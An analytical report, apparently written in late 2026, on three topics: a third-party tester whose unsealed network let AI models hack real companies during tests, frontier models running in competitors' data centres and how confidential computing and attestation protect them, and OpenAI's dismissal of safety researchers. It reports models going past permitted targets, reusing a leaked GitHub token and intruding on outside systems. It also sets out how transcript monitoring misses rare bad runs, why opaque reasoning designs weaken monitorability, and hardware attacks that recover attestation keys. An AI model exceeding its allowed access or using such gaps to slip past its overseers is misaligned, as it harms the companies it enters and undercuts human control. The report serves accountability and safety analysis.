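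Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure at a conference in London on 3 November, and said staff had not set up the "isolation guards" as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the repair was "very straightforward" and that Irregular had made it "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day somebody found the fault, since the intrusions had begun in April and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew of the open connection until late July.

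Nobody was watching closely enough to notice in between. Anthropic says that both companies could have checked every path to the internet before starting, monitored the logs in real time and read the transcripts more thoroughly. Of these measures, the check beforehand was the most promising. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n transcripts is roughly

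1 − (1 − n/141,006)⁶.

Someone who read 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing a bad one, and would have needed to read about 45,000 for a 90 percent chance. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine takes seconds, but the tester has to do it on every machine the model can reach, because the open connection in Anthropic's tests was on machines that Claude accessed during the exercise.

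A test at the UK government's AI Security Institute that same July shows how live monitoring can help. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted targets. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute had an obvious reason to watch the traffic because it knew its network was online, whereas Irregular believed its own was sealed.

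According to OpenAI, its model in that test reused an access token for GitHub, a site for storing code, that another developer's model had left in public view. The token was not a trade secret, but a tester that runs competitors' models on connected systems has to remove what one model leaves behind before starting the next.

### How the discovery reached the other clients

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on Thursday 23 July and identified its three incidents the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on Wednesday 29 July, and says it notified all relevant developers by the end of the month. OpenAI was therefore warned five days after Anthropic identified the incidents, and Anthropic took three of those days to tell Irregular. If Anthropic had called Irregular on Friday, Irregular could have checked other clients' tests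 over the weekend.

Five days is quick compared with the time it took to discover the fault. Anthropic's first intrusion happened in April and Google's in May. If Irregular or Anthropic had noticed the April intrusion at the time, and the warning had travelled as fast as it did in July, Irregular would probably have closed the connection before Gemini used it. The fault was discovered only because OpenAI had an unrelated accident and published an account of it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

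Google emphasised that its model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company. This limited the damage but alerted no one, and Google learned of the intrusions only two to three months later. When a model stops because its target is real, there is a fault in the test, so testers could set the exercise to halt and alert a person whenever this happens.

Irregular's clients learned of the incidents much sooner than the public did. On 7 August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether the three companies then known to be affected were the only ones. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and gave no details. Irregular later said it had already told every relevant developer by then, including Google. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but by withholding the information it left the public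 with a count it knew was too low.

A week later, Irregular published a long postmortem. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that it gave no total of the intrusions. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised it for "marketing spin" and for making several compromises sound like one. Irregular used similar language in September, when it said that Google's case was not "a materially separate incident". That is reasonable if incidents are counted by the fault that caused them, but it was certainly a separate incident for the three companies that Gemini entered.

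Google's reason for waiting was that the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it detected the mistake. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look and sets the rules, whereas these three had invited nobody. Google did tell the three companies and the federal authorities, which was the most urgent duty. But other testers and their clients could have checked their own networks seven weeks earlier if every developer had published as soon as it knew.

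### Notice duties in a testing contract

The developers and Irregular have not published their contracts, so it isn't known whether these set a deadline for giving notice. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of a test with outside partners, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping. It also promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents. These are sensible things for a contract to cover, though it is surprising that they still needed work for tests with the safeguards off.

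The contract has to require the tester and the client to tell each other about faults within a set number of hours. A duty on the tester alone would not have been enough here, because Irregular learned of the fault from a client. The tester also needs permission to warn its other clients, which a strict confidentiality clause could prevent. It can tell them that certain test machines were online without revealing whose model used the connection or how well the model did. OpenAI reports that Irregular told it about related incidents at other developers, so confidentiality did not stop the warnings in July.

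The contract should also specify who contacts a victim. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations itself and had not reached one of them by 30 July. Irregular says only that "affected entities were contacted as part of the investigation". If each company assumes that the other will do this, the victim may not learn that its passwords are in test logs.

It is less clear who would have to pay for the damage. Meta attributed the error to Irregular, while Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A contract can divide the cost between a developer and its tester, but it would not normally bind the company whose systems the model entered. That company could try to sue either of them.

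NAAIMES, an international network, had already published general best-practice guidance for outside testers in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers the process from choosing tests to running them. One focus is capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers who get better at this also need to isolate their tests more securely.

### One tester or several

Very few people can do this work. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Lahav co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, so he helped define the security levels for developers and also runs a company that tests their models. If every developer insisted on a tester of its own, some would get a less skilled one.

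Results from a shared tester are also easier to compare. In 2025, Irregular ran Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 through 48 challenges. If it gives a competitor's model the same challenges under the same conditions, a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models. With separate testers, one developer's model might look safer only because its challenges were harder. A shared tester can also fix a fault for all its clients at once, and it is best placed to recognise that four strange reports have the same cause.

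Using separate testers, like using separate data suppliers, limits how many developers a single failure can affect. If the four developers had each used a different tester, Irregular's mistake would have affected only one of them. Sharing a tester also makes it harder to judge how common such mistakes are. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures by Meta and Google trace back to the same fault, so they provide little evidence of how often other testers make such mistakes.

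Dividing the testing among several firms would create other risks. More people would handle unreleased models with the safeguards off, and each firm would have to build a secure network, perhaps with less money than Irregular, which has raised $80 million.

However, the company that writes and scores the exercises doesn't have to run the network they take place on. Writing realistic exercises and judging how a model attempts them takes rare skill, but cutting a machine off from the internet is ordinary work. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A shared tester could write and score the exercises while each developer ran them on its own network, or at least checked the tester's network for outside connections before every test. A fault in one network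 would then stay there, and the scores would remain comparable. But a developer with more control over the test would have more opportunity to influence the result, so the tester would still need the full logs.

### What changed afterwards

According to an unnamed source cited by Semafor, Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them. It is also preparing a white paper on running such tests safely. Anthropic promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts and vet its suppliers more rigorously, and was discussing an outside review with METR. By September, Anthropic had also temporarily halted some AI training and reorganised, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Google said it had worked with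 its partner on changes to the testing process, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), but did not describe them. Meta promised a full retrospective.

No developer is known to have dropped Irregular. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He has an interest in saying so, but none of the four developers has contradicted him. By contrast, Google planned to leave Scale over what Meta might learn, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor over what hackers might have taken. Irregular's failure did more demonstrable harm than Meta's investment in Scale, but the harm was to other people's systems. A specialist in testing models is also harder to replace than a company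 that recruits graders.

Cutting off internet access may not be a lasting solution. Lahav and the AI Security Institute both argue that some hacking skills can be measured properly only if the model has controlled access to realistic online systems. This is a reasonable argument, since a real attacker would be online and could download tools. But a tester who deliberately gives a model internet access has to state which systems are off limits and monitor the traffic throughout. The institute did both, and models still went beyond the limits, perhaps partly because it had not told them how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute then took six days to tell OpenAI after detecting the activity, three times as long as Irregular took after hearing from Anthropic.

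## Running models in other companies' data centres

Anthropic runs Claude on machines owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which build competing models. A contractor such as Irregular can test a model through a connection without having its weights, but a host's machines must hold the weights to run the model.

### Where Claude runs

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which US companies file before selling shares to the public, made its arrangements clearer on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic trains and runs Claude in Amazon's data centres and on Amazon's chips, and also uses Google's chips. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* adds that Amazon has dedicated a whole campus, Rainier, to Anthropic's models.

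In May 2026, a few months after SpaceX merged with xAI, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic linked the deal to higher usage limits for subscribers, which suggests that it wanted the site mainly to run models rather than train them.

Elon Musk wrote that he "was ok leasing Colossus 1" to Anthropic because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. By June, SpaceX was describing a deal that covered both sites and about 325,000 chips, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Claude may therefore now run at the site where SpaceX trains Grok.

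The figures below come from different versions of Anthropic's filing and from its suppliers' own filings. Some are minimums and others are maximums.

| Host | Anthropic's commitment | Builds competing models | Owns shares in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes | None reported |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Yes | Yes |
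| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion, to 2033 and 2034 | None known | None reported |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion over seven years | None known | None reported |

The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The SpaceX figure is from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The figure for Nscale and Lambda is from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which repeats it from a press report on a draft. The Akamai figure is from Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026).

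Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, though reports differ on their size. Bloomberg put Amazon's at roughly 9 percent in October. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, citing TechCrunch, gives 14.7 percent for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google after the company's IPO. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent, so the higher figure is presumably based on a different count of shares.

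These shares carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board. As a shareholder, Amazon can therefore learn less about Anthropic's plans than Meta can about Scale's through Alexandr Wang's seat on Scale's board.

In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its unreleased models with nobody outside the company except Microsoft, its technology partner. During 2025 it signed up Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon to supply computing power, and in 2026 Amazon's cloud began selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI could still be keeping unreleased weights only on Microsoft's machines, but it has not published a list of the hosts that hold them.

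### What a host can reach

A host's power over a developer's model depends on which layers of the system the host controls. The table describes what a host could do if the developer added no protection of its own.

| Layer | What the host controls | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Doors, racks and electricity | Remove a disk, attach a device to a machine, or switch the machine off |
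| Machine | Firmware, the built-in software that starts first | Change how the machine behaves before the developer's programs load |
| Hypervisor | The software that divides one machine among customers | Read the memory of any customer's programs, including loaded weights |
| Storage | Disks and backups | Copy the files on them |
| Encryption keys | The key service, if the developer uses the host's | Unlock files that the developer has encrypted |
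| Network | Cables and switches | See where data goes, how much and when, or block it |

Encryption protects the weights on the disk and on the way to the chip. The developer can keep the keys in its own hardware, so someone at the host who copies a disk gets only encrypted data. But the machine has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and whoever controls the hypervisor could then copy them from memory. A developer that rents whole machines can avoid a shared hypervisor, although the host still supplies the firmware.

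Hosts can restrict their own staff too. Amazon says that its Nitro system, which does the hypervisor's work on its cloud machines, gives employees no way to read a customer's memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine the claim. The review is more specific than a general security certificate, but it covered only one company's design at one time.

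Even with perfect encryption, a host can learn some things about a model. Dividing the size of the weights file by the number of bytes used to store each weight gives the approximate number of weights, which most developers now keep secret. A 2-terabyte file at one byte per weight, for example, would mean about 2 trillion weights. The host can also monitor electricity use and network traffic. Training makes thousands of chips work in step for weeks, so the host can probably tell when a large run starts and ends.

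Using another company's data centre also weakens one of the main protections for model weights, which is a limit on how much data can leave the network. If that limit runs on the host's equipment, the host can bypass it.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so a hypervisor that reads the memory sees only scrambled data. The developer also needs to know that it is dealing with a genuine protected machine before it sends the weights. The chip provides this proof through attestation, which works as follows:

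1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The developer's key server sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together and returns them.
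5. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the key for the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected part of the machine.

The server releases the key only if the signature on the fingerprint and random number is valid, the fingerprint is on the approved list, and the random number is the one the server has just sent. The last condition stops the host from replaying an old proof from a machine it has since altered.

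Both the chips that run AI models and the ordinary processors beside them need this protection. Nvidia introduced it for AI chips with the H100, which exchanges encrypted data with the processor. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, and relies on that memory being hard to reach because it is sealed inside the same package as the chip.

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip's manufacturer. This adds protection at Colossus, where SpaceX owns the building and Nvidia made the chips, because neither company could forge an attestation alone. It adds less when Anthropic uses Google's chips in Google's data centres, or Amazon's chips in Amazon's, because the host also designed the hardware that produces the attestation.

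### Attacks and repairs

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with current Intel and AMD processors. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they observed the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered the keys used for attestation. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the team showed that this also undermined attestation for Nvidia's chips. Another team, led by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, had defeated protections on older memory with a device that cost about $50.

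Both attacks require someone to handle the machine. Intel and AMD responded that their products do not promise to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That may be enough for a bank worried about hackers abroad, but not for a customer worried about the host, the one party that can always get to the machine. Guards, locked cages and cameras help against a lone technician, but they are less useful against the host itself, which usually employs the guards.

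Manufacturers have been quicker to repair flaws that an attacker could exploit through software:

- ETH Zurich researchers disclosed RMPocalypse in October 2025. It let a malicious hypervisor interfere while an AMD processor was setting up its protection, and AMD issued a fix.
- In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, which disturbed programs inside AMD's protected machines. AMD had prepared updates before they published it.
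- Google and Intel reported in February 2026 on a joint review of Intel's version of the technology. They had found five vulnerabilities, one of which could have exposed a whole protected machine, and Intel fixed them.

The host normally installs these fixes, so a developer might worry that it will leave an old flaw open. Attestation helps because the signed report can include the firmware version, and the key server can refuse keys to any machine that is out of date.

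### The cost in speed, and who uses it

Encryption slows a model down slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) reports that an H100 processed 4 to 8 percent less text with encryption on, and that the loss shrank with larger workloads. The models tested were far smaller than Claude, so the loss could be different for a model spread over many chips. If the same loss applied to everything Anthropic will rent from SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month, the lost capacity would be worth $124 million to $248 million a month. That is a lot of money to guard against something no host is publicly known to have done, but little compared with the value of the weights.

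RAND recommended confidential computing in 2024, and OpenAI called that year for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until a verified machine loaded them. In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) published a design for confidential inference, which means running a finished model under these protections. Google has gone further in one product, which lets customers run Gemini in their own data centres on Nvidia chips with confidential computing. This is meant to protect the customer's questions from Google and Google's model from the customer.

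At least one developer says it relies on this technology when a leading model runs in another company's data centre. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly claimed that it runs all its frontier weights this way. Anthropic uses three families of chips, and each would need its own protections and checks. Jason Clinton said in 2025 that the company also applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments, but he did not specify which controls a host's own engineers would face.

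### Contracts and the host's own interest

Where technology cannot stop a host from looking at a developer's model, a contract can forbid it and set penalties. Outsiders cannot judge how well Anthropic's contracts do this. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement but blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. The interest rate on Broadcom's loans is public, but the public knows less about who at a host may open a machine that holds Claude.

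Under the published terms of its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Copying Anthropic's model weights would presumably be one, so Amazon would risk losing a customer that has promised it $110 billion.

Amazon and Google would also damage their own investments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts each of their stakes at more than $100 billion at the price of $83 a share that Anthropic set in November. If G is the gain from stealing, L the loss if the theft comes out and q the chance that it does, a calculating host would leave the weights alone when

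qL > G.

Suppose exposure would cost Amazon $20 billion in lost profit on the contract and a fifth of the value of a $100 billion stake. L is then $40 billion, and even a 10 percent chance of discovery makes the expected loss $4 billion. The figures are invented, but they show why a large shareholder is in some ways a safer host than a company with no stake.

Amazon has a financial reason not to steal Anthropic's model weights, because the theft would reduce the value of its investment in Anthropic. A data centre technician who sold a copy would not bear that loss. In 2025, Anthropic's representatives were unsure how its security standard treated staff at the cloud companies, so theft by those staff is more worrying than deliberate theft by Amazon's management.

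SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, but it probably has income from the company to protect. An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors consider the identification sound but not certain, because neither company's filings confirm it.

### Power without the weights

A host can learn about a developer's business without looking at its model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their own cloud accounts. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales produced 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The three companies also compete with Anthropic, and they can see which customers provide nearly half its revenue and how much those customers use Claude.

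Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the cloud companies are "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" that have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". They may learn more through their financing, because Amazon and Google, which sell competing models, have to know whether Anthropic has met the targets attached to their money. Amazon releases up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, and Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets.

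The cloud companies could also favour their own products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists Anthropic's worries about their pricing, where they place Claude in their catalogues, how well they integrate it with their other services, and access to computing power. A host could list Claude less prominently or deliver chips later without breaking any encryption, and Anthropic might struggle to prove that competition was the motive.

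Anthropic has limited ways to retaliate against the three companies. It owes them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, although Sean points out that it pays only as they deliver the capacity. If it used less of Amazon's cloud than it had promised, it would have to pay the difference.

The danger with SpaceX is that it could withdraw the capacity. Either party can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could take back the first part in April 2027. In June it told the US securities regulator that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. In February he had written that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*, but he changed his mind after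 a week of meetings in the spring. He could change it again, and if SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would have three months to find another site of this size.

### Why accept a competitor as host?

Google planned to leave Scale within days of Meta's investment, yet Anthropic keeps its weights, which are worth far more than a grading guide, on machines controlled by four competitors. Three factors could each explain the difference: how easily the supplier can be replaced, how much it can see, and how well technical controls isolate the customer's information.

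Technical isolation is the weakest explanation for why developers accept competitors as hosts. A developer can encrypt its files and rent separate machines, while a data supplier's workers have to read the instructions. But developers accepted competitors as hosts before the best protections existed. OpenAI was using Microsoft's cloud by 2019 and Anthropic was using Google's by early 2023, but cloud customers could not generally rent AI chips with confidential computing until 2024. Developers also stayed with their hosts after the attacks of 2025.

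What a supplier sees in the course of its work explains more. Scale's managers learned their customers' plans through their ordinary work. A host can do its job without reading what it hosts, and an employee who copied weights from a server's memory would be clearly breaking the rules and might leave traces. A developer can more easily trust a competitor not to break in than to forget what it has been told. But Anthropic also lets the cloud companies see its sales and prices, which are useful to a competitor, so visibility cannot be the whole explanation.

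The best explanation is how easily each supplier could be replaced. Scale's competitors wanted Google's work and could start quickly. By contrast, computing power was scarce. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was heading for eightyfold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Its users were complaining about outages and limits. SpaceX had an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to spare, partly because it had trouble connecting it to its other sites for work on Grok (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

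Anthropic has spread its work among several hosts. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who calls this deliberate. Using several hosts protects Anthropic if one fails or raises its prices. It does less to reduce Anthropic's reliance on competitors, because about four fifths of the commitments in the table of hosts are to companies that build their own models. It also puts copies of the weights on more companies' machines.

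The independent hosts are growing, and Anthropic has promised Nscale, Lambda and Akamai up to about $98 billion. If Anthropic rents from SpaceX mainly because machines are scarce, it will probably move work to independent hosts once they have enough machines running. It can give SpaceX notice from January 2027.

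## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", The Standard reported. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of taking anything to a competitor. The dispute is over what they told outside researchers who study the dangers of AI, and how they shared it.

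The secret behind the dispute matters for both competition and safety. Reasoning models work through a problem in written steps, called the chain of thought, which staff can read to see what a model is trying to do. In 2025, Korbak and Balesni co-led a paper urging developers to preserve this ability, known as monitorability. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Such a design is an algorithmic insight, so a developer has good commercial reasons to hide it. Safety researchers want to know about it because it could weaken one of the main ways to detect a model's misbehavior.

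### How the investigation began

Balesni and Korbak were in contact with Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had criticised Anthropic's security standard in 2025. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and had drafted a proposal for developers to avoid the less transparent designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel and by August had written a similar proposal with colleagues. He says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt.

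After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let the nonprofit METR investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

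On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers and others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

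### What each side says

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied mishandling information or being The Information's source, and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement, as reproduced by Financial Express, does not describe the breach.

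The more specific reasons come mainly from the researchers, who say they heard them in conversation.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He had permission and removed the secrets | The same reply about Signal |
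| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | The access itself was not the problem |

Wang says OpenAI left her with access to an executive's inbox for nearly a year after she asked for it to be removed. If so, the company failed to apply least privilege, regardless of her conduct. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake in September, told the executive immediately and shared its contents with nobody. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, its objection must concern something else, which it has not identified.

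Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability, according to his post as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The public evidence does not settle this. All three had posted about safety in September, and Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. OpenAI tolerated such posts at the time, and Korbak had publicly praised it for letting him criticise it. But a company that tolerates public criticism can still lose patience with an employee who presses it to let outsiders see more.

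OpenAI has not said that any of the three was The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking to the press. The investigators may have found that someone passed on a secret, or only that someone used a forbidden app for permitted conversations. Passing on a secret would justify dismissal far more easily. Because some messages were deleted automatically, OpenAI may be unable to show what they contained, and the researchers may be unable to prove that the messages were harmless.

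OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings, the rules it applied or a description of the information. It has a fair reason to keep some of this private, since a full account might reveal the secret. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation either. The need for secrecy does not explain that, because they would already know any secret they had shared.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying, because it had found the recorder hidden in its executive conference room the day before it confirmed the dismissals. Nobody has linked the two cases.

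### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that they were dismissed after an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

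Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company objected to his contact with a think tank and to a message telling a friend that advanced AI would probably become a government project. Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI #8* that if this account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext for firing him. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that July that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. Like Balesni and Korbak, Aschenbrenner maintained that his contacts were normal at OpenAI.

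OpenAI's old exit terms could stop leavers from criticising the company and let it cancel their vested shares. *OpenAI open to federal safety testing* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had voided these terms and had never used its right to cancel shares. Wang, Korbak and Balesni could therefore publish their letter without facing penalties under those terms.

### Evaluators inside the company

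A contract with an outside evaluator is the most direct way for safety information to leave a developer with permission. The contract determines which employees may tell the evaluator about which models, and what the evaluator may publish. The evaluator must also protect the developer's secrets. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the METR researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

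For METR's Hugging Face inquiry, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). With so little time, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". Employees who know the systems can correct such errors quickly, so evaluators lose a lot when staff are afraid to talk.

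In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access inside the company. Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for its assessors, in which it asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). According to Reuters, both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

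Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October and OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Team and time | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public |
| METR at OpenAI | Not published | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not published |
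| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Redactions, and restrictions on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not published | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

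Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's team has company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. But only METR has this access so far. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, has less access and needs approval to publish.

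Even METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic excludes architecture because it considers the risk of a leak high. But a new architecture could make a model harder to monitor, and the exclusion prevents METR from inspecting the designs that worried the dismissed researchers. METR can still test whether a finished model solves long problems without writing out its reasoning, but only after the developer has paid to train it.

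METR's first report under the arrangement, published on 5 November, was about how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

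OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the team's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time.

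The rules on talking to staff matter most for someone in Balesni's position. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules keep rumours and accidentally shared secrets from reaching the public, but they also prevent an employee from taking a complaint about OpenAI to Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

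Transluce's contract has one useful safeguard. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so executives cannot keep them from the committee. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody in this first phase is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a "pretext for stepping away" from outside auditors. OpenAI kept working with METR, even though METR has since hired Greenblatt, but gave it a narrower task than METR had proposed.

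### Sharing between developers

Balesni's proposal needed more than an evaluator, because a developer that gives up an efficient but opaque design will fall behind competitors that adopt it. OpenAI agreed in its 9 October statement that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment. To make that commitment, developers would have to tell each other something about the designs they are giving up.

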